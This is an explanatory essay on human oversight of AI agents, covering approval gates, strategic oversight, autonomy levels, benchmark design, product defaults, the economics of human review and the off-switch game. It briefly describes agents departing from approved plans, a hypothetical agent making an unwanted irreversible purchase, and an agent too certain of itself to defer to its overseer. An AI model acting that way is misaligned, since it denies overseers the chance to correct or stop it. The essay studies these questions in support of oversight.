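# Human oversight of AI agents: optional or essential

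## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of an AI agent is the work people do to direct, check and, if necessary, stop it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on people's behalf over several steps, using tools that act on the world. Each use of a tool, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment, is a tool call. An agent can make a mistaken payment before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it.

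*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines oversight as a person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" only if that involvement improves the decisions. The paper concentrates on supervision while the system runs, but much of the work of overseeing agents comes before or after that.

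### One purchase, seven places to act

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy forty desk chairs. The agent searches suppliers' websites, compares prices and delivery dates, drafts an order and pays the invoice by bank transfer. A language model proposes each step. The software around the model holds the passwords and spending caps, shows the approval prompts and carries out the tool calls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness. Because of the harness, a model that can pay freely in one installation may have no way to pay in another.

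When the manager sets the goal, she sees only her own words. "Buy forty good chairs" leaves out the budget and whether a non-refundable order is acceptable, and she may not notice the gap because the answer is obvious to her. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they, too, often could not tell in advance how much they had to spell out.

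**Setting limits.** She can cap the order at £6,000 and bar non-refundable purchases. If the harness enforces these rules, they apply even while she is asleep. But she is approving kinds of action without seeing each one, so the cap would allow a £5,900 payment to a fraudster. A list of approved payees and their account numbers would stop that payment, if somebody thought to create one beforehand.

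**Approving the plan.** The agent proposes to compare five suppliers, choose the cheapest that delivers by the end of the month, and pay on invoice. The manager can spot that the plan ignores warranties, or that the firm already has a contract with a furniture supplier, but she can't catch a wrong account number because the agent has not yet received an invoice. She also can't tell whether the agent will follow the plan. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent had gone on to do, but agents sometimes depart from their plans.

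When a manager is asked to approve a payment, the screen shows the payee, the account number and the amount. Comparing the account number with the one on file will catch a substitution. But the prompt doesn't show the agent's earlier decisions. The agent may have rejected a better supplier an hour earlier because it misread a delivery date, so the purchase can be a bad one even if every field on the screen is correct.

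Zhu and Cai point out that a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, so showing an approver more calls does not obviously help. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver must judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, follow the plan across its steps and remember what the agent has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support these tasks.

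A live log lets the manager notice an agent that is repeating the same steps or reading a strange website, but only if she is watching and quick. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched their agents work, and that the few who did mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this is because the developers handed over small tasks that finished fast, so the finding may not apply to an agent that runs all night. It may also not apply at other companies, since most of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft.

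An off switch prevents an agent's next tool call but does not undo earlier ones, so it may leave an order that the supplier has accepted and nobody has paid for. More generally, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against irreversible actions. If the agent asks for permission after it has sent the money, the manager has, in Zhu and Cai's terms, received a notification and has no control.

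**Inspecting the result.** She can spot a wrong model or an overcharge on the receipt or when the chairs arrive. By then the money has been spent, though she can dispute the charge and tighten the limits for next time. Checking one result at a time also misses patterns. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical secretary agent that declines meetings for an academic. Each refusal has a decent reason, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students who need supervision. A purchasing agent could similarly come to favour a single supplier, and only someone who read a year of orders together would notice.

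AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments that agents carry out, has two modes that differ in what the user approves. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves both it and the payment. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves. The agent then fills the basket and signs for it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software checks the purchase against the user's constraints.

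In AP2's *Flow Examples*, if a constraint remains unresolved, the merchant can return an error that brings the user in to approve the final purchase herself. The protocol also produces signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute. An absent user gives up the chance to reject a purchase that meets every constraint but is still not what she wanted.

### Gates, switches and strategic oversight

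The usual terms for human oversight come partly from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* when the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts, and *on the loop* when the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a more precise test, which is to ask what would happen without the person. The person is in the loop if the process would produce nothing, and on the loop if it would continue.

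A prompt that waits indefinitely for the manager's approval is a gate, while a message saying that the agent will pay in sixty seconds unless she objects is a switch. The two screens might look almost identical, but if she is at lunch, the payment goes through only with the switch. An older scale of automation puts the approval and the veto window on adjacent levels, as though one were just slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind, and this seems right, because under the veto window her inattention counts as approval.

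They also use "on the loop" for a person who reviews logs afterwards and corrects future behaviour, and for one who sets constraints before the system runs. The same manager can hold several of these positions at once. She might approve payments, have the power to stop emails to suppliers, and set the limits on everything else.

Two more terms describe what the person decides. In *action-level approval*, a person accepts or rejects individual tool calls, usually through a permission prompt. In *strategic oversight*, people set an agent's goals and limits, judge its plans, and decide when it must stop. This distinction is independent of the one between gates and switches. If the agent cannot start until the manager approves its plan, she is in the loop even though she approves no individual actions. So a promise to keep "a human in the loop" does not specify whether that person will see the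 agent's plan or details such as an account number.

Baum and colleagues give the fullest case for strategic oversight. They start from Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, the study of how people supervise automatic machinery. Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Monitoring suffers most as automation grows, because attention drifts and constant checking defeats the purpose of automating. The supervisor's useful work therefore shifts to planning before a run and learning after it.

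They propose that a person delegating to an agent write down the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the values it should weigh in unclear cases, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. One such condition is "Ask me if the supplier's bank details have changed", which calls for action-level approval at a moment when the prompt is worth reading. Their argument is philosophical, and whether busy managers would write such instructions well is an empirical question.

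### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The table applies their five roles to the chairs. The example systems follow their classification of products and research prototypes as of June 2025, and the products may have changed since.

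| User's role | In the chair purchase | Control the user keeps | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The manager does the buying; the agent summarises reviews when she asks | She plans, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, an assistant |
| Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work | She can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent |
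| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which chairs she prefers | She gives feedback and requests changes | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which writes research reports |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a signature for the payment | She approves consequential actions and can choose when it must ask | Cognition's Devin, a coding agent |
| Observer | The agent buys the chairs and she reads the log | She has an emergency off switch | Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft |

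(OpenAI's Operator is, confusingly, not in the operator row.)

A user who moves from consultant to approver gives up more oversight than it may seem. In Feng and colleagues' example, the consultant reviews the agent's plan and can have it changed, while the approver's agent displays the plan and carries on without asking for comment. The approver can still catch a wrong account number, but she no longer has a review step for catching a bad plan. Her remaining check also depends on the agent stopping before consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably identify those actions as an open problem.

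### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action is one that could cause serious harm, is hard to reverse, or affects people who did not ask for it. The concept matters because people cannot approve everything an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' tasks grow longer, and proposes using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine where humans should make decisions. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

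*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research prototype of a web agent in which a model screens each proposed action. The model's instructions require a person's approval for anything irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, such as making a purchase or sending an email, but not for an ordinary web search. When in doubt, the agent must ask for approval.

*Severity* is the simplest of the three tests. An agent that sends a year's furniture budget to a stranger's account does far more harm than one that orders forty chairs for the wrong office.

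On *reversibility*, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A bank transfer to the wrong account fails because the money comes back only if others cooperate. Emailing a confidential floor plan to a supplier also fails, because deleting the message does not remove what the supplier has learned. A refund compensates for a loss without restoring the earlier state, and an action that can be compensated for may still do serious harm in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not use reversibility as a measure of severity.

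On *who is affected*, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of an agent's action partly by whether its effect stays within the user's own files and accounts or reaches another party, and whether it gives someone standing access. Adding a supplier to the list of trusted payees moves no money today but could allow every later payment to that supplier. Outsiders have a particular claim because they never chose the agent. For example, a small workshop that buys timber for an order the agent then cancels had no say in the agent's goal, limits or plan. Zhu and Cai conclude that such people need notice, a way to contest what happened, and an institution accountable for it.

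Read literally, the third test covers every email to a supplier, so applying the definition takes some judgement, and people's judgements differ. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a register that rates software tools on a five-step scale of reversibility. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and 67 were stricter. Neither set of ratings can be assumed correct, but the reasons for the mismatches are more informative than the count. They included different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could repair it. Both depend on the office where the tool is running as much as on the tool.

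### Three senses of "optional"

People who call oversight of agents optional can mean quite different things, and each has its own opposite.

Oversight can be optional by definition when a system counts as an agent because it can work without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, included only systems that could "operate with minimal human oversight" and settle important matters without a user constantly directing them. The same criterion still accepts systems that rely on a person for critical decisions, and it starts at the collaborator level, so a purchasing agent that stops before every payment could still qualify. By contrast, oversight is essential when the process cannot finish without a person, as in AP2's "Human Present" mode, where the user must approve the final basket.

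Oversight can be optional *by setting*, when a user or an employer is free to switch the prompts off. The setting is locked if a company's policy or its administrator prevents the user from changing it. Oversight can also be optional *in law*, when no statute or regulation makes it a legal duty.

Legal requirements for oversight don't always match what the software enforces. A cautious firm may lock its approval prompts even where no law requires it, while a firm with a legal duty may use software that lets any employee turn the prompts off. In AP2, the user cannot skip approval in "Human Present" mode, but somebody chose that mode instead of the other one.

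Calling oversight "mandatory" also doesn't specify which decision a person must make. A rule that the manager must sign every payment requires action-level approval, but she can comply by clicking without reading. Under a rule requiring strategic oversight, a named person must set the budget, approve the plan and be able to halt the agent, but the agent could still pay the wrong account without breaking the rule.

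## How definitions, benchmarks, standards and products leave oversight to choice

Policymakers and AI companies mostly agree that people should oversee agents. But the usual definitions of an agent, the tests that compare agents, a widely used standard for connecting them to tools, and the default settings of many products all allow for an agent that nobody supervises.

### Definitions

The 2025 AI Agent Index included only products that could work "with minimal human oversight", pursue high-level goals, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. Staufer and colleagues made some of these conditions concrete, requiring, for example, that a product could make at least three tool calls on its own and write to a computer as well as read from it. They took the conditions from earlier papers and offered no definition of their own. Those papers don't all mean the same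 thing by working without supervision.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can achieve complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision". This describes an ability, so an agent that could buy forty chairs on its own is just as agentic if the office manager insists on approving the payment.

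Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also treat a system's setup as part of what makes it agentic. One of the four characteristics they list as making a system more agentic is "directness of impact", the degree to which its actions affect the world "without a human in the loop". On this measure, adding an approval prompt makes the purchasing agent less agentic, even though the model is the same. They warn about increasingly agentic systems and insist that calling software an agent takes no responsibility away from people.

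*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) allows the most human involvement. The Index bases its allowance for agents that rely on a person for critical decisions on the paper's intermediate level of autonomy.

OpenAI's wording has spread most widely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) traces it from OpenAI to a nonprofit advocacy group, whose version policy writers then cited. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses a similar phrase, "limited supervision", as does the first *AI Agent Index* (2025), with "only limited human involvement". None of these phrases implies that people ought to leave agents alone. They also allow strategic oversight, since a person can set a goal and a budget without directly supervising each step. Shavit and colleagues assume throughout that people define the goals.

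If "agentic" is a selling point and an approval step makes a product less agentic, a company has a reason to remove the step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes the reduction in step-by-step supervision as "part of the product".

### Benchmarks

A typical agent benchmark gives the agent a complete description of a task, leaves it to work alone and checks the result. The research organisation METR uses this approach to estimate "time horizons", a popular measure of progress in AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each task, with limits on time and text processed, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The tasks are mostly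 in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check.

According to METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can be left alone for eight hours. METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, so nobody can say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project independently or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR also warns that an agent needing half as many interventions may not halve the supervisor's work, because its remaining failures will probably be more complicated.

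METR uses clear instructions to make the comparison between agents and human contractors fair, and automatic scoring to make it practical to run about a thousand attempts per model. The method cannot measure what supervision would have added, and it does not imply that supervision is unnecessary.

Standard benchmarks also give an agent no credit for asking. Suppose the office manager forgets to mention her budget. One agent guesses £6,000 and happens to be right, while another asks her. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that standard benchmarks would score the two identically. The second agent may do worse if nobody is there to answer.

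HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, rewards agents for asking good questions. Its 300 tasks come from existing benchmarks in software engineering and database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, and the agent discovers most of these gaps only after it has started work. The agent can call a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague and answers only questions about a real gap.

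The benchmark scores the asking separately from the task. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and *recall* is the share of gaps it resolved. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, it has 80% recall and 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is then 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking many irrelevant questions.

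Given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39%. On the software tasks, its rate fell from 69% to 9%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because an agent fails a task unless it resolves every gap. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. A more lasting result may be that a smaller model improved at both asking and solving when Trinh and colleagues trained it on a reward based on Ask-F1. The gains carried over from one kind of task to the other, which suggests that agents can learn when to ask if they are rewarded for it.

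HiL-Bench rewards requests for information, but an agent could get a perfect score without asking permission to spend money. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests for permission too. Its 516 tasks take place in nine simulated apps, including imitations of Amazon and Spotify. In one example, a user wants to return a shirt and buy a larger one. The agent may have to ask which shirt she means, tell her that the larger size is out of stock, or get her approval because the price has gone up. The scoring software checks whether the agent sought confirmation as well as whether it finished the task.

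The best agent tested, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, and 78.1% when Chen and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge in advance, so much of the difficulty lay in dealing with the user.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) examined what happens when instructions are incomplete. They blurred or removed either the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks, then ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. They recorded requests for clarification but never answered them, so an agent that stopped to ask left its task unfinished.

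Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but they cut compliance with the intended constraints by 73 points. A benchmark that scored only completion would have missed nearly all of the damage from unclear constraints. The compliance score included rules that nobody had told the agents, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they disobeyed. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents' questions would have rescued some unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the violations. This is a good argument for stating limits at the start, because an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists is unlikely to ask about it.

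*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a similar test, LHAW, a set of 285 underspecified tasks on which models differed widely in how they sought clarification. The simulated users in HiL-Bench and AppWorld-UL have the correct answers ready, and AM-Bench has no user at all, so none of the three measures whether a busy manager would give a sensible reply.

### The word "SHOULD" in the Model Context Protocol

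The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to databases and other software tools. Of the 30 products in the Index, 20 support it. Its official specification states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls.

The capital letters follow RFC 2119, a 1997 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to do something else in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the implications first. The implementer decides whether its reasons are valid, so a company that switches off approval prompts for an overnight job can still claim to follow the specification.

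MCP uses MUST for other safety measures. A server, the program that offers the tools, MUST validate its inputs, control access, limit how often clients call it and clean up its outputs. A client, the program that calls the tools for the model, SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and SHOULD show her the data it is about to send, in case the call would leak something. MCP also uses SHOULD for its recommended 128-character limit on tool names.

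The specification gives only a general reason for not requiring human approval, which is that developers are free to choose whatever interface suits their needs. Presumably some of those needs involve agents that run when no person is present, though the specification does not mention them. Another possible explanation is that a protocol can't require what nobody can verify, and a server that receives a tool call can't tell whether a person approved it. However, a client can't tell whether the server cleaned up its outputs either, and the specification says servers MUST do that.

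The wording is current, with the same sentence appearing in both the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page and the latest draft. Under both, clients MUST treat annotations describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which indirectly helps the human approver. Without this rule, a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as harmless, and a client that relied on the label might not ask the user.

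### What products do by default

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidate products and kept 30: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. For each product they filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demos, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

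The table gives the main findings of Staufer and colleagues on human control. The rows overlap, and some products appear in none of them.

| What the documentation describes | Agents (of 30) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands | 3 | Coding and command-line agents |
| Confirmation only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying | 4 | Browser agents |
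| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 | Include ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon |
| Little or no chance to intervene during a run | 5 | Include Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | Not listed individually |
| Autonomous running, with no stop control mentioned | 4 | Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n |
| Running after deployment with no person involved in the task | 6 | Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n, OpenAI AgentKit |

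A product with no documented stop control may still have one. The Index also can't show what share of all AI products run without supervision, because Staufer and colleagues excluded products that need constant input.

The business platforms split oversight into two stages. While building an agent, an employee chooses its triggers, permitted actions and safeguards, usually on a visual canvas. Afterwards, an event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody watching. IBM watsonx and n8n appear in both of the table's last two rows, so a business that uses them this way depends heavily on the limits its employee set beforehand. On some platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

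Consumer products differ in the approval they require by default. ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive operations such as completing a purchase, whereas Comet, once started, runs without such approvals. A user who switched from ChatGPT Agent to Comet could lose this check without having decided to give it up. HubSpot Breeze, a business platform, requires approval by default, but agents triggered automatically by events can run in the background without it.

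Some researchers think this variety is desirable. Feng and colleagues want developers to adjust an agent's autonomy to suit its use and the intended user experience. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a way of designing software around agents in which the human checkpoint is a basic component, alongside agents, tools and data sources. The designer decides whether to include checkpoints and specifies where they go, and the surrounding software enforces them on the agent.

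### Who treats oversight as optional

Many organisations using agents in 2025 supervised them closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot, conducted between April and November of that year. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% had people check the outputs. At one company, the agent recommends fixes for failing computer systems and engineers carry them out.

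Pan and colleagues found that the teams set these limits deliberately, because they considered their problems complex and the agents' planning unpredictable, and because long runs caused delays. They accepted a less capable system so that they could control it. Research prototypes ran for noticeably more steps, which suggests that developers test autonomy in the laboratory and reduce it before customers use the system.

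The survey's respondents probably skew towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the figures as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is also a crude measure of oversight, because in ten steps the office manager's agent could choose the chairs, draft the order and pay the wrong supplier.

The two studies cover different kinds of agents, which helps explain why these findings seem to conflict with the Index. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 had built agents that follow a fixed workflow, such as preparing an insurance approval. Staufer and colleagues' Index covered general-purpose products that anyone can obtain and excluded systems that companies use only internally. An organisation that builds an agent for one job knows which steps are risky and has experts available.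 The seller of a general-purpose agent knows neither the job nor the user, so it has more reason to leave the decision about oversight to somebody else.

The field therefore does not uniformly consider oversight optional. Even Shavit and colleagues, whose definition is based on limited supervision, recommend that users authorise important decisions such as large irreversible payments. They also suggest that agents could periodically "time out" until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them.

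The literature that treats oversight as optional is mostly technical, and it does so mainly by saying little about oversight. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They found a clear account of how the agent uses tools in 40 documents, but of where a person or a policy could stop it in only 6. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also stress that a system can have controls that its public documents don't mention.

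Some authors do give reasons for limiting oversight. Shavit and colleagues write that restrictions make agents less useful, that people who must approve many decisions will consider each one less carefully, and that frequent questions harm usability and privacy. They leave open whether some actions, such as forming a contract, should always need a person's approval. Shi and DiFranzo add that checking every step is expensive and interrupts long tasks. These objections apply mainly to approving individual actions. A spending cap or a list of approved suppliers interrupts people only when the agent reaches the limit.

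Other explanations are inferences. METR's reasons for leaving people out of benchmarks concern fair comparison and practical scoring, which does not support the inference that engineers consider people unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues propose that high scores on fully specified tasks encourage companies to deploy agents whose judgement about when to ask has never been tested. That is plausible, but they do not trace any company's decision to a benchmark score.

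When developers make oversight optional, the work usually falls to users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users now do almost all of it. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell them to review claims and double-check for mistakes, but the products give them hardly any means of doing so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi believe that developers and deployers should share the work. They also observe that developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from system quality.

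An example from Shavit and colleagues shows how little a user may be able to do alone. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and she notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the agent more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required her approval for purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. The only precaution the paper lists for the user is never to have let the agent buy anything.

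## When a human check is worth its cost

Checking an agent's work takes a person's time and makes the agent wait. A check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time and delay, a condition that can be written as a short formula.

### The break-even point

Take a single action, such as paying an invoice. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. A review costs c, and the reviewer has a catch rate of d, which is the share of harmful actions she blocks. She also wrongly blocks a share f of the good actions, at a cost of B each time, perhaps because the chairs arrive late. On average, the review prevents a loss of p·d·L. It costs c, plus (1 − p)·f·B for the good actions she blocks. It pays when

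p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each action, so a review costs $2, and she never blocks a good action. The review breaks even when the expected loss, p·L, equals $2 divided by the catch rate. That expected loss is $20 at a catch rate of 10%, $4 at 50% and about $2.22 at 90%. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent and the reviewer catches half of the frauds, reviewing an invoice under $4,000 costs more than it saves on average.

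Wrongly blocked actions make a human check harder to justify. If a reviewer stops 2% of good payments and each mistake costs $50, the average cost of a review rises by nearly $1, and the break-even point at a 50% catch rate rises from $4 to about $6.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives much the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In this version, review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the software read an item correctly and r is the chance that an error remains after review. Since r can include mistakes that reviewers introduce, it may be better to skip review when the software is very reliable, even if review is free. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assigns separate costs to missed problems and false alarms. With a perfect reviewer,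 its rule simplifies to p > c/L.

Under the formula, a company should review either all or none of a large batch of identical actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the assumption that unreviewed errors feed into later actions, so each unreviewed action becomes riskier as the unreviewed share grows. The share worth reviewing then rises gradually with the expected harm. In the paper's example, a company should review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm from each is a third of the cost of a review, and 92% if it is four-fifths. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, the company should review every action. The model's parameters are invented, and its assumption that a reviewer catches every error makes review look better than it is.

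The formula also works for strategic oversight, where one decision covers many actions. If the office manager spends an hour listing approved payees, it costs $60, or 6 cents per payment over 1,000 payments. Even if the list stops only half of the harmful payments, it pays once the expected loss per payment exceeds 12 cents. (This ignores the cost of blocking a legitimate new supplier, which could be considerable.)

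### More actions than anyone can check

A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking actions, at two minutes each, can check 180 a day. If a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day, she checks 3.6% of them. The company would need 28 reviewers to check them all, so in practice someone must choose which actions to check.

The riskiest actions aren't always the best ones to check, because the value of a check also depends on how likely the reviewer is to spot the mistake. Suppose one payment has an expected loss of $50 because of a mistake the agent made an hour ago, which the reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting. Another has an expected loss of $10 because of a changed account number, which she has a 90% chance of spotting. Checking the first saves $5 on average, while checking the second saves $9.

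*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking an AI's answers for review by risk with ranking them by what review could fix. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, both rankings sent them almost the same number of wrong ones, but ranking by what review could fix left less exposure to error afterward. It sent reviewers nearly all the answers with altered numbers but none with a distorted scope. A company that ranks this way needs some other protection against the errors that reviewers never see.

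Once the reviewer's day is full, a review costs more than $2 because it displaces another one. If the least valuable check on her list would save $30, a new check should replace it only if it would save more. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as a congestion cost, the extra waiting that each new demand on a person's attention creates for everything else in the queue.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to check them all. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and the model labelled only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, 40 of the 5,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer would have 140 checks left over. But nearly half of those tool calls were for software engineering, in which an agent may edit dozens of files before it does anything permanent. An agent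 that mostly emails suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers of oversight based on risk. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify a person of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

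### Small risks over long runs

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error in each action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Suppose the reviewer checks 36 of those actions at random, the same 3.6% as before, and catches 90% of the errors in them. The chance of a serious error getting through falls only to 62%. Checking all 1,000 would cut it to about 10% and cost $2,000.

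Whether full review is worth $2,000 depends on whether an error causes further losses. The agent makes one serious error per 1,000 actions on average. If that error costs $1,000 and does no further damage, full review saves only $900, which is less than it costs. If one error ruins the whole run, L has to be the value of the run, and full review may well be worth the money.

Real errors aren't independent, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly calculates that an agent that gets 99% of steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. It treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from mistakes and because one mistake can make the next more likely. In a dataset it cites of 2,518 runs, agents seldom noticed their own mistakes, and many never recovered from the first one. A check soon after the first mistake could therefore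 prevent much more harm than that mistake would cause by itself.

It would help to know when in a run agents tend to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that their failure rate is roughly constant throughout a task, which fitted METR's data on long tasks well. If so, an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would need tasks of about an hour and a half to succeed 90% of the time, and tasks of about nine minutes to succeed 99% of the time.

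Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, which would favour early checks. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that data pooled from different tasks cannot show whether it does. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, so the runs that last longest are mostly on easy tasks. The failure rate would therefore appear to decline even if it were constant within every task.

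### When an agent should ask

So far the company has decided which actions a person checks. An agent can also decide for itself when to ask, and the best-known formal model of that choice is the off-switch game. In the version analysed in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent wants whatever is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it.

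Suppose an AI agent is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a human overseer who always judges correctly yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she allows the action only when it is good.

If she errs with probability e in either direction, deferring yields 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e. This is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so even a judge slightly better than a coin toss is worth consulting. This is the earlier formula in another form, with p = 0.3, L = 20, B = 10, d = 1 − e, f = e and no review cost. If review does have a cost, the judge must be more accurate. When she errs a fifth of the time, deferring is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.4.

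The agent defers because it is uncertain. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, it would expect only +8 from deferring to a judge who errs a fifth of the time, so it would act without her. Sometimes that is the right decision, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an agent that is wrongly certain would also act without the judge.

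Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the balance between an agent too sure of itself to defer and one that defers too often to be useful.

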